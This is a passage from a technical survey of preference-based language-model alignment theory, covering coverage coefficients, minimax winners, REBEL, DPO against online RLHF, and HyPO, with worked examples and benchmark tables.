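Maximum likelihood controls errors in preference probabilities. Dividing a small probability error by the slope of the logistic curve gives the error in the reward gap $z$. Near the flat ends of the curve, this multiplies the error by about $e^{|z|}$. If rewards range from 0 to $R_{\max}$, the largest multiplier is $\kappa=2+e^{R_{\max}}+e^{-R_{\max}}$. The number of comparisons needed scales with the inverse square of the allowed probability error, so reaching a given reward accuracy takes a factor of $\kappa^2$ more comparisons, which grows roughly as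 $e^{2R_{\max}}$. The factor $\kappa^2$ is about 26 for $R_{\max}=1$, 23,000 for $R_{\max}=5$ and 485 million for $R_{\max}=10$.

The squared factor is conservative because the labels are less noisy when one response nearly always wins. For a single pair, the variance of the estimated gap after $m$ comparisons is about $1/(m\,\sigma'(z))$, which still grows exponentially, but as $e^{|z|}$ rather than $e^{2|z|}$.

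With a fixed dataset, the problem can be real and not just a weakness of the proofs. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 6 and 7, and the dataset only compares them with a poor response of reward 0. Their win rates against it differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, so telling them apart at two standard errors takes about 5,500 comparisons for each response. Comparing the two good responses with each other would have taken only 15 comparisons.

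A learner that can request new comparisons can choose informative ones. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) introduces such an algorithm, SE-POPO, whose sample size does not grow exponentially with $R_{\max}$. All earlier bounds for online methods had this exponential factor, and Xie and colleagues (2024) had conjectured that it might be unavoidable. The 2025 paper argues that the factor matters in practice because one response often beats another almost every time, which implies a very large $R_{\max}$ under the Bradley–Terry model. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the work that avoids the factor does so by optimising preference regret, which is based on the chance of winning a comparison instead of the reward. These methods rely on collecting new comparisons, so they do not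 help a learner with a fixed dataset.

### Preferences with no underlying reward

Everything so far assumes that a true reward explains the judges' choices. Real preferences may be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and no reward function can reproduce that. Huang and colleagues therefore allow arbitrary preference probabilities. They aim for a minimax winner, the policy that does best against its strongest rival, instead of the best policy. They measure how far a learned policy falls short by the duality gap, which is twice the margin of its strongest rival. A rival's margin is its chance of beating the learned policy minus its chance of losing to it.

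In this setting, covering the target policy is no longer enough. A small example with three responses shows why. The data come from a model that gives A and B half the time each and never gives C.

| Match | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | Even | Even |
| A against C | A wins 75% | C always wins |
| B against C | C always wins | B wins 75% |

The minimax winner is A in Problem 1 and B in Problem 2, with a coefficient of only 2 in both cases. But the data contain only comparisons between A and B, which each wins half the time, so they look the same in both problems. The learner's best hedge is to give each response a third of the time. In each problem, some rival then beats it 58 per cent of the time, for a duality gap of one third, and more data of the same kind cannot reduce this gap.

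The example cannot occur if preferences come from a reward function. If A and B are evenly matched under the Bradley–Terry model, they have equal rewards and must do equally well against C. Without a reward function, confirming that a policy has no strong rival requires comparing it with its rivals, including those that the data barely cover.

Huang and colleagues prove the general result with a pair of problems that also differ only in the true preferences. In each problem, some minimax winner has $C_\infty$ of at most 2. Yet for any algorithm and any number of comparisons, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in one of the two problems, even when the algorithm is given the two possibilities for the true preferences.

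A sufficient condition is unilateral coverage, in which the data cover the winner paired with every possible rival. Its coefficient is the largest value of

$$\frac{\pi(a\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{MW}}(b\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}$$

over all policies $\pi$, prompts and pairs of responses, where $\pi_{\text{MW}}$ is the minimax winner. If the data in the example came from a model that gave A and B 45 per cent each and C 10 per cent, the winner's own coefficient would be about 2.2 and the unilateral coefficient about 22.

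Huang and colleagues also show that an iterative version of their algorithm χPO can work with less coverage. For any threshold $C$, the learned policy's duality gap is at most the sum of two terms. The first is a statistical error proportional to $C$. The second is how much better the strongest rival does against the learned policy than the strongest rival within chi-squared divergence $C$ of the reference policy. A poorly covered rival therefore adds little to the bound if some well-covered rival is nearly as strong.

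## REBEL: sampling from a base distribution and the current policy

Pessimistic methods guard against errors that a fixed dataset cannot reveal. A learner that can generate and score new responses can instead keep checking its estimates on its current responses. Gao and colleagues build REBEL ("regression to relative reward based RL") on this idea. If an update overrates a response, the policy starts to give it often, so the next round of data contains many examples of it.

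### One round of training

REBEL needs a reward function $r$ that can score any response. In practice this is usually a reward model that someone has already fitted to comparisons. Round $t$ has three steps:

1. Draw prompts and, for each one, a response $y$ from the current policy $\pi_t$ and a response $y'$ from a base distribution $\mu$.
2. Score both responses with $r$.
3. Choose as $\pi_{t+1}$ the policy $\pi$ that minimises, summed over the pairs,

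$$\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right]-\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]\right)^2 .$$

The base distribution can be human writers, an existing dataset or the current policy $\pi_t$ itself, and need not be the base model. The current policy supplies one response of each pair and is also the reference policy for the update. Training does not use the comparator $\pi^*$, which appears only in the theorem.

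The loss comes from the closed-form solution that also underlies DPO, with $\pi_t$ as the reference policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z_t(x).$$

The normalising constant $Z_t(x)$ is intractable, but subtracting the equation for $y'$ from the equation for $y$ cancels it, as in DPO. The loss is the squared difference between the two sides of the resulting equation. Unlike DPO, which fits binary preference labels and keeps its reference policy fixed, REBEL fits the size of the reward difference and measures each update from the current policy.

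The three responses from earlier have base-model probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards 0.50, 0.55 and 0.40. The second response's reward is 0.05 higher than the first's, so with $\beta=0.1$ the log odds of the second against the first should rise by 0.5, which takes the odds from 0.10 to 0.165. Each pair determines only how the odds between its two responses should change.

Another option is to keep single responses and approximate the constant $\beta\log Z_t$. The developers of Kimi K1.5 and K2 replace it with the average reward, according to *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026). In the three-response example, the average reward is 0.504. The exact value is 0.505 when $\beta=0.1$ but 0.527 when $\beta=0.01$, so the approximation is accurate only when the penalty is strong. Huang, Jiang and colleagues reach the same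 conclusion for the general case in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026). Their sample bound for the Kimi version grows as $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed regret, compared with $1/\varepsilon^3$ for paired responses.

Pairing has its own drawbacks. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares regression on rewards with regression on reward differences. Taking differences removes any part of the reward that depends on the prompt alone, but it can increase the variance of the estimate, and for linear reward models neither approach is always better. Pairing also requires both responses to a prompt to be in the same micro-batch (the small group of examples that a processor handles at once). *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) points out that this interferes with the usual ways of balancing load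 across processors.

### The error assumption and the theorem

Gao and colleagues assume that in every round the mean squared value of the bracketed error is at most $\varepsilon$ on new pairs from the same two distributions. Here $\varepsilon$ denotes a squared error, which the change-of-distribution inequality wrote as $\varepsilon^2$. This is a standard assumption in supervised learning, and it does not guarantee accuracy on responses that neither $\pi_t$ nor $\mu$ produces. If log probabilities and rewards are both linear in the same $d$ features, $\varepsilon$ is typically of order $d/n$ for $n$ pairs.

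Theorem 1 then says that, with a suitable $\beta$, at least one of the $T$ learned policies satisfies

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;O\left(\sqrt{\frac1T}+\sqrt{C_\infty(\pi^*)\,\varepsilon}\right)$$

for every comparator $\pi^*$, with $C_\infty$ taken relative to $\mu$. This is a single-policy guarantee, and REBEL obtains it without any confidence bound or worst-case reward.

The constants in the $1/\sqrt T$ term can be large. The term is $2A\sqrt{\log|\mathcal Y|/T}$, where $A$ bounds the advantages that the updates imply and $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of possible responses. For responses of 53 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, $\log|\mathcal Y|$ is about 573. With $A=1$, reducing the term to 0.1 would take 229,000 rounds. The logarithm appears because the proof assumes that training starts from a uniform policy, which is never the case for a language model. The same argument works from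 any starting policy $\pi_0$ if $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)$ replaces $\log|\mathcal Y|$, where $\pi^*$ is the comparator. If that divergence is 30 nats, reducing the term to 0.1 takes 12,000 rounds.

### Why the learned policy's error carries no ratio

Each update implies a reward, $f_t=\beta\log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$, with error $e_t=f_t-r$. The loss is the mean squared difference between $e_t(y)$ and $e_t(y')$. Because the two responses are independent given the prompt, the loss equals the sum of the variance of $e_t$ under $\pi_t$, its variance under $\mu$, and the squared difference between its means under the two distributions. None of these terms is negative, so each is at most $\varepsilon$. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt does not affect the updated policy, because it cancels when the probabilities are normalised.

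The next step treats the updates as exact for the rewards $f_t$. In each round, the KL divergence from the comparator to the learned policy falls by at least $1/\beta$ times the comparator's advantage over $\pi_t$ under $f_t$, minus $A^2/\beta^2$. KL divergence cannot be negative, so this advantage cannot stay large for many rounds. Averaging over $T$ rounds and choosing the best $\beta$ gives the $1/\sqrt T$ term.

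It remains to replace $f_t$ with $r$, which changes the comparator's advantage by the difference between the average error under $\pi^*$ and the average error under $\pi_t$. Measuring both from the average under $\mu$ gives

$$\big|\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[e_t]-\mathbb E_{\mu}[e_t]\big|\le\sqrt{C_\infty(\pi^*)\,\varepsilon},\qquad \big|\mathbb E_{\pi_t}[e_t]-\mathbb E_{\mu}[e_t]\big|\le\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

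The bound on the left is the comparator's error and uses the change-of-distribution inequality. The bound on the right is the learned policy's error. It contains no density ratio because half of the training responses come from $\pi_t$. (Gao and colleagues combine the two more loosely, into $\sqrt{10\,C_\infty(\pi^*)\,\varepsilon}$.)

Suppose an update overrates the third response by 0.20 and is correct about the other two. If both responses in each pair come from the base model, only 2 per cent of pairs contain the third response exactly once, and the mean squared error is 0.0008. Once $\pi_t$ gives the third response half the time, 50 per cent of pairs contain it exactly once, and the same mistake produces an error of 0.02. A regression that keeps its error near 0.0008 in every round therefore cannot keep making this mistake.

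These results are relative to the reward function that REBEL uses, which may be wrong. If a reward model overrates the third response by 0.20, REBEL can fit the model's scores perfectly and will move the policy towards that response. For a learned reward, Theorem 1 bounds only the optimisation term of the three-part regret decomposition. The two reward-error terms remain, and their coefficients are defined relative to the comparisons used to train the reward model. Pessimism may still be needed for the reward model, even though REBEL makes it unnecessary in the regression.

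### Sampling from another policy

REBEL draws $y$ from $\pi_t$ by default. Gao and colleagues also allow another sampler $\nu_t$, but the bound then includes a further coefficient, $\max_{x,y,t}\pi_t(y\mid x)/\nu_t(y\mid x)$. This ratio measures how well the data cover the learner, whereas $\pi^*/\mu$ measures how well they cover the comparator. If both responses come from one fixed distribution, the data must cover every policy that training produces, so the guarantee again requires something close to all-policy concentrability.

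*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) finds the same division for a related KL-penalised method that learns only from a fixed sampler. The regret bound requires coverage of all policies when the method uses the average penalised reward of the responses to a prompt as its baseline. Shifting this baseline by a constant makes the method pessimistic, and the bound then requires coverage of only one policy.

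In one experiment, Gao and colleagues generate five responses from $\pi_t$ for each prompt and pair the best with the worst, as ranked by the reward model. Best-of-5 serves as $\mu$, so that the data cover better comparators, and worst-of-5 serves as $\nu_t$, which widens the reward gap. They state that worst-of-5 still covers $\pi_t$. If $\pi_t$ gives the top-ranked response to some prompt with probability 0.2, best-of-5 returns it with probability $1-0.8^5=0.67$. Worst-of-5 returns it only if all five draws produce it, which has probability $0.2^5=0.00032$. The ratio $\pi_t/\nu_t$ is then 625, which is finite, as the theorem requires, but the ratio grows quickly for rarer top-ranked responses and reaches 100 million for one with probability 0.01.

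The true error is probably much lower than this coefficient suggests. Best-of-5 often samples the responses that worst-of-5 leaves out, and the regression controls the error under both samplers, so it is enough for an equal mixture of the two to cover $\pi_t$. The mixture covers middle-ranked responses least well, but it gives even these at least 5/16 of their probability under $\pi_t$, so the ratio of $\pi_t$ to the mixture never exceeds 3.2. This argument requires the best and worst responses to come from separate sets of five. Gao and colleagues take both from the same five, so the two responses are not independent and the proof does not apply exactly.

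Training on old samples does not always add another ratio. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar squared loss on responses from a copy of the policy that can be 400 gradient steps out of date. That copy is also the reference policy in the loss, so the 400 steps amount to one long REBEL round, in which $\pi_t$ generates the data and the new policy moves away from $\pi_t$. The method matched a publicly available coding model on a programming benchmark with about a third as many generated responses.

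### How the ratios multiply

The penalty in each round limits departure from $\pi_t$, which is itself moving away from the base model. Take rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=10$, a step size of $1/\beta=0.1$. Both $\exp(r/\beta)$ and $Z_t$ lie between 1 and $e^{0.1}$, so one exact update changes the probability of any response by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.105. These factors multiply from round to round. After $t$ exact updates,

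$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(t\,r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

and 100 updates allow a ratio of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, relative to the base model. The result is the policy that a single update from the base model would produce with $\beta=0.1$. A hundred cautious steps and one bold step end in the same place.

Whether the ratio gets near its limit depends on the rewards. In the three-response example, 100 updates raise the second response's probability only from 0.09 to 0.14. After 1,000 updates, it is 0.94, and the third response's probability has fallen to about $3\times10^{-8}$.

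The growing ratio to the base model does not appear in Theorem 1, because every round collects new responses from $\pi_t$. It still matters for a reward model trained on the base model's responses, which must score text that was rare in its training data. Gao and colleagues therefore subtract $0.05\log(\pi_t/\pi_{\text{base}})$ from each score in their summarisation runs. Under exact updates, $\log(\pi_t/\pi_{\text{base}})$ then converges to the score divided by 0.05, plus a constant for each prompt. This is the classical RLHF solution with $\beta=0.05$, which still allows very large density ratios.

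Many runs use $\pi_t$ for both responses, and Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, present this as the standard form of REBEL. The comparator's coefficient is then $\max\pi^*/\pi_t$, which changes every round, and Theorem 1 assumes that it stays bounded. With exact updates, a response with the highest reward never loses probability, but with regression errors it could. Huang and colleagues (2026) show that, for softmax policies over fixed features with linear rewards, $\pi_t$ continues to give the best responses at least half as often as the base model did on most prompts, partly because REBEL resets its reference every round.

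### Summaries and chat

In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested REBEL on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human-written summaries. They trained Pythia models of three sizes and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the human ones. The baselines included iterative DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Iterative DPO samples from $\pi_t$ and updates relative to it, but uses only which response scored higher. PPO was then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. The win rates are percentages, and the KL divergence from the base model is in nats.

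| Method | Win rate, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B | Win rate, 6.9B | KL, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.9 | 28.2 | 45.2 | – |
| DPO | 42.7 | 53.7 | 68.4 | 64.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 63.1 | – | 28.1 |
| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 | 77.6 | 27.2 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 | 78.1 | 29.0 |

REBEL leads at every size, but its lead over PPO at 6.9 billion parameters is well within the variation between training runs, and the PPO figure there comes from another paper. The comparison between DPO and iterative DPO comes closest to testing the effect of sampling from the current policy. Iterative DPO scores 4.5 and 9.4 points higher, but the comparison is imperfect because DPO learned directly from the human preference data and iterative DPO learned from a reward model's scores. REBEL's further gain over iterative DPO cannot come from coverage, since both methods draw their response pairs from $\pi_t$,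 so it must come from REBEL's different loss, which uses the size of the reward gap.

At 2.8 billion parameters, DPO's summaries had about the same average reward-model score as PPO's (2.40 against 2.37), but their win rate was 14 percentage points lower. The DPO policy was also more than twice as far from the base model in KL divergence. This could be because the reward model becomes less accurate far from the base model, though the experiment does not isolate the cause.

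The best-of-5 and worst-of-5 experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran for three rounds, each over the whole prompt dataset. DPO used the same pairs as REBEL's first round. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 figure corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.9 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
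| DPO | 44.9 | 41.6 | 34.0 |
| REBEL, round 1 | 48.3 | 41.8 | 34.5 |
| REBEL, round 2 | 50.0 | 48.5 | 30.4 |
| REBEL, round 3 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 30.0 |

The second round improved the AlpacaEval score but lowered the Arena-Hard score, and the third improved neither. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training prompts. Another possible explanation is that the reward model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the base model, which these runs did not penalise. The decline is consistent with Theorem 1, which guarantees only that some policy in the sequence is good, not necessarily the last.

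Little else in the theorem applies to this experiment. With three rounds, rewards between 0 and 1 and $A=1$, its $1/\sqrt T$ term exceeds the largest possible regret unless the comparator is within 0.75 nats of the starting policy. The proof also requires $\beta$ to be at least $A$, but the three rounds used $\beta=10^{-6}$, $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-2}$. At $10^{-6}$, fitting a reward gap of 0.01 requires a log-ratio difference of 10,000 nats, or about ten nats per token for a response of the maximum length. Training is very unlikely to have come near that target, so the regression error was probably larger than the theorem assumes. A direct test would vary $\mu$ while holding the regression error fixed, but none of the published runs does this.

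## DPO and online RLHF: covering every policy or only those near the reference

REBEL limits its learned policy's error by scoring new responses from that policy in every round, whereas DPO never samples from the policy it trains. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO's data must cover every policy it might output, while online RLHF's data need only cover the policies near the reference. Early papers often described DPO and classical RLHF as equivalent because both start from the same KL-penalised objective and can use the same comparisons.

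The RLHF learner fits a reward model to the fixed comparisons, then draws responses from its current policy, scores them with the reward model and computes the KL penalty on them. "Online" here refers to this sampling from the current policy, which requires no new human judgements.

### Two coverage conditions

Song and colleagues assume that the data come from the reference policy, so $\mu=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and that true rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$. They include the KL penalty when they judge a policy:

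$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\pi}[r^*(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The comparator $\pi^*$ maximises $J_\beta$, and regret here means $J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)$.

Global coverage requires $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\le C_{\text{glo}}$ for every policy, prompt and response. This is all-policy concentrability, measured by the largest ratio.

Coverage within a KL ball requires the same kind of bound, but only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most $k$ nats. We write $C_{\text{loc}}(k)$ for the largest ratio among those policies, which is at most $C_{\text{glo}}$.

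### A policy that fits the data and leaves it

Suppose a prompt has three responses and the reference policy never produces the third. With $\beta=0.1$, the last column below shows a policy with the same DPO training loss as the comparator.

| Response | Reference | True reward | Comparator | Possible DPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.845 | 0.692 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.155 | 0.127 |
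| Third | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.181 |

The policy in the last column multiplies the comparator's first two probabilities by $e^{-0.2}$ and gives the remaining probability to the third response. Its implicit reward is then 0.02 too low for both responses in the data. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between these two rewards, which is correct, so the policy minimises the loss. But the third response has reference probability zero, so the policy's KL divergence from the reference is infinite and $J_\beta=-\infty$.

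Song and colleagues prove that whenever global coverage fails in this way, some policy with an arbitrarily small reward error on the data has $J_\beta=-\infty$. They prove a similar result for identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss.

The infinite regret comes entirely from the penalty, as expected true reward falls only from 0.508 to 0.488. However, a policy that gives the third response 99 per cent of the time has the same DPO loss, provided it keeps the same odds between the first two. The third response could also be much worse than it is here.

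Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that it is unclear whether DPO would ever output such a policy. Their objection is reasonable for this example. If each response has its own logit and plain gradient descent starts from the reference, the loss has no gradient with respect to the third logit, so that response stays at probability zero. But when Song and colleagues simulated DPO training with 500 unrelated responses, half of them missing from the data, the average probability of the missing responses rose. The proposition establishes which policies the data and the loss permit, but the policy that training produces also depends on the optimiser and on how the network shares parameters between responses.

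### The guarantee under global coverage

Let $e=\hat r-r^*$ be the error of DPO's implicit reward, with mean squared value $\varepsilon$ under the reference. The DPO policy is the exact maximiser of the KL-penalised objective for its own implicit reward, so the optimisation term in the regret is never positive. The KL penalties cancel between the true and fitted objectives, which leaves

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi_{\text{dpo}})\;\le\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^*,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{dpo}}}\big[e(x,y')-e(x,y)\big].$$

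Each response in the pair has a density ratio of at most $C_{\text{glo}}$ to the reference, so the pair has a ratio of at most $C_{\text{glo}}^2$. The average is at most the root mean square, and changing the distribution to pairs from the reference gives

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi_{\text{dpo}})\;\le\;\sqrt{C_{\text{glo}}^2\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(e(x,y')-e(x,y))^2\big]}\;\le\;C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

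This is Song and colleagues' positive theorem for DPO. Treating the two responses separately, as in the earlier regret split, improves the bound to $2\sqrt{C_{\text{glo}}\,\varepsilon}$. The number of comparisons needed then grows linearly with $C_{\text{glo}}$ instead of quadratically.

The theorem assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on the reference's own responses. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can fail when the policy class cannot express the true reward. In their example, three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, the reference is uniform, and the policies have probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. No density ratio exceeds 3. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises $\theta$ to fit them, which lowers the probability of the second response, the best one. With $\beta=1$, that probability drops from 33 to about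 9 per cent, and the expected reward from 2 to about 1.85. Equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would have lowered $\theta$ instead, so the failure requires both a restricted policy class and unbalanced data.

Restricting the policy class can also help. Suppose three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, the reward equals the feature, and the data contain comparisons of only the first two. Starting from a uniform reference with $\beta=1$, DPO with a policy that is log-linear in the feature gives the responses probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. It lowers the probability of both responses in the data and raises that of the best one, which was not in the data. Song and colleagues prove that this can happen with linear features in general, and suggest that it explains why DPO often lowers the probability of preferred and rejected responses together. The same data would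 have produced the same policy if the third response had been a bad one.

### Bounded rewards keep RLHF within a KL ball

For RLHF, assume that the learned reward $\hat r$ always lies between $-R'$ and $R'$. The RLHF policy maximises the penalised objective, so it scores at least as well as the reference, which pays no penalty:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{rlhf}}}[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{rlhf}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r].$$

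The two average rewards differ by at most $2R'$. Rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{rlhf}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

The same argument, applied to the true reward, shows that the comparator is within $2R/\beta$ nats of the reference. If $R\le R'$, both policies are therefore inside the ball. The proof for DPO then applies with the smaller coefficient, and the regret is at most a constant times $C_{\text{loc}}(2R'/\beta)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the reward model's mean squared error under the reference.

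The bound on $\hat r$ is essential. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model with unbounded scores could make RLHF fail too, but they consider this unrealistic because practitioners clip or normalise rewards. DPO's implicit reward is a scaled log density ratio, which the method does not bound on responses outside the data.

### How much of the separation survives

A small KL divergence does not rule out a huge density ratio. Suppose the reference gives a response with probability $e^{-100}$, while a policy gives it 10 per cent of the time and otherwise copies the reference. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is only about 9.7 nats, but the density ratio for that response is nearly $e^{98}$. Song and colleagues note that, in general, the ratio can grow exponentially with the KL divergence divided by the response's probability under the policy. They therefore assume that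 $C_{\text{loc}}$ is reasonably small.

If the class contains every policy, that assumption is nearly as strong as global coverage. Consider a policy that gives the rarest response, with reference probability $1/C_{\text{glo}}$, a fraction $p$ of the time and otherwise copies the reference. Its KL divergence is at most $p\log C_{\text{glo}}$, because KL divergence is convex. Setting $p=k/\log C_{\text{glo}}$ keeps it inside the ball, so

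$$C_{\text{loc}}(k)\;\ge\;\frac{k}{\log C_{\text{glo}}}\,C_{\text{glo}}\qquad\text{for } k\le\log C_{\text{glo}}.$$

A language model's final softmax layer gives every response positive probability, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is finite and the literal $-\infty$ cannot occur. But for the 53-token responses considered earlier, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $e^{573}$. If it equals $e^{573}$ and the ball has a radius of 40 nats, the local coefficient is at least 7 per cent of the global one.

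The closed form of the RLHF policy gives a better bound than the KL ball does. For rewards between $-R'$ and $R'$, it limits every density ratio to $\exp(2R'/\beta)$. When $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, this limit is $e^{40}$, or about $2\times10^{17}$, compared with $e^{573}$ for the KL ball. It is still too large to give a useful guarantee. Even with the square-root form of the bound, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 would require a root-mean-square reward error of about $10^{-10}$.

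The harm in the DPO example remains if the third response's reference probability is tiny instead of zero. If it is $e^{-100}$, the policy in the table has a KL divergence of about 18 nats and $J_\beta\approx-1.3$, compared with 0.51 for the comparator.

Song and colleagues conjecture that RLHF with a KL penalty cannot do well when the data cover only the comparator policy. χPO uses a chi-squared penalty, which is strong enough to guarantee good performance with such data.

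### HyPO: a KL penalty on fresh samples

The analysis suggests a repair for DPO. If one could discard every policy with a KL divergence above $2R'/\beta$ before fitting the comparisons, DPO would have the same guarantee as RLHF. Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which Song and colleagues propose, approximates this by maximising

$$\ell_{\text{dpo}}(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

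where $\ell_{\text{dpo}}$ is the DPO log-likelihood on the fixed comparisons. Each training step also draws new responses from the current policy and uses their log density ratios to estimate the gradient of the KL term. Nobody has to label these responses, so HyPO needs no reward model. In the three-response example, the penalty would act as soon as the policy began to give the third response.

Song and colleagues tested HyPO on TL;DR with two Pythia models and three random seeds, in much the same set-up as the REBEL experiments. Standard deviations are in brackets.

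| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2 (2.5) | 44.9 (1.3) |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 (2.4) | 27.1 (2.3) |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4 (0.4) | 69.0 (3.1) |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 (1.9) | 49.0 (4.2) |

KL falls a lot at both sizes, but the gain in win rate is clear only for the larger model, since the difference at 1.4 billion parameters is less than two standard deviations. The gain is also small compared with the effect of other training choices. At 2.8 billion parameters, Gao and colleagues' DPO run beat HyPO by 3 points and their PPO run beat it by 17. Song and colleagues say the remaining gap to online RLHF may mean their theory misses some of the online method's benefits, such as a reward model that generalises better.

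HyPO's policies are still much too far from the reference for the theorem to be informative. Since $C_1$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, a divergence of 49 nats means an average density ratio above $10^{21}$. The experiment supports using the penalty in practice but does not confirm the predicted dependence on coverage.

For general chat, Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of 10.

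| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.10 | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| DPO | 7.75 | 28.4 | 30.9 |
| HyPO | 8.09 | 30.7 | 32.2 |

HyPO avoids DPO's drop in score on MT-Bench and does slightly better than DPO on AlpacaEval. HyPO also used a penalty on response length in this experiment, so the KL term may not explain all of the improvement. Generating new responses also makes HyPO slower. One pass over the data took 18 hours, compared with three for DPO.

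### Loss curvature and coverage of one policy

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion about offline methods in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*. Their theorem applies to DPO, IPO and several related methods, and requires the data to cover only the target policy $\pi^*$. For DPO under the Bradley–Terry model, $\pi^*$ is the KL-penalised optimum. The bound depends on $C\delta/c$, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient of $\pi^*$, $\delta$ is how far the training loss is above its minimum, and $c$ is the curvature of the loss.

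This result is compatible with Song and colleagues' because the two papers measure failure differently. Agarwal and colleagues bound $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)$, which averages over responses drawn from the target policy. For the policy in the three-response table, that divergence is 0.2 nats, while the divergence from the learned policy to the reference is infinite. They also assume that every policy's log probabilities are bounded, which rules out the zero probability in the counterexample and caps the learned policy's density ratios.

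The curvature of the loss determines how tightly a small excess loss constrains the policy. The logistic loss flattens as the log-ratio gap between the preferred and rejected response grows, so large errors in the gap barely change the loss. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere and penalises overshooting its target. Agarwal and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on TL;DR with both losses and measured the average gap and the curvature at the end of training.

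| Loss | Log-ratio gap | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Squared (IPO) | 4.7 | 2.0 |

DPO's summaries improved for about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, whereas IPO's stayed good. The log probabilities of both preferred and rejected summaries fell sharply under DPO but only mildly under IPO. These measurements fit the theory, but they were taken after the collapse, which may have partly caused the low curvature. IPO's squared loss also does not remove the need for coverage, as Song and colleagues' counterexample shows. The squared loss corresponds to a less realistic model of judges, in which the chance of preferring a response rises linearly with the reward gap.

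### Offline and online training compared

Experiments mostly favour online training, though coverage is only one possible reason. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained policies with the IPO loss on four preference datasets, changing only where the responses came from. At equal KL divergence from the starting policy, online training generally won more comparisons, and its best result was higher on every dataset. They then tested whether online training did better because its data covered more responses, but coverage alone did not convincingly explain the gap. Offline training did improve when its responses came from a distribution close to the starting policy.

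In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the model that generates responses receives the latest weights. Offline DPO generates all responses with the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Semi-online DPO updates the generator every few steps (ten in the table), and online DPO updates it at every step. They also ran group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online reinforcement learning method that scores each response against others to the same prompt.

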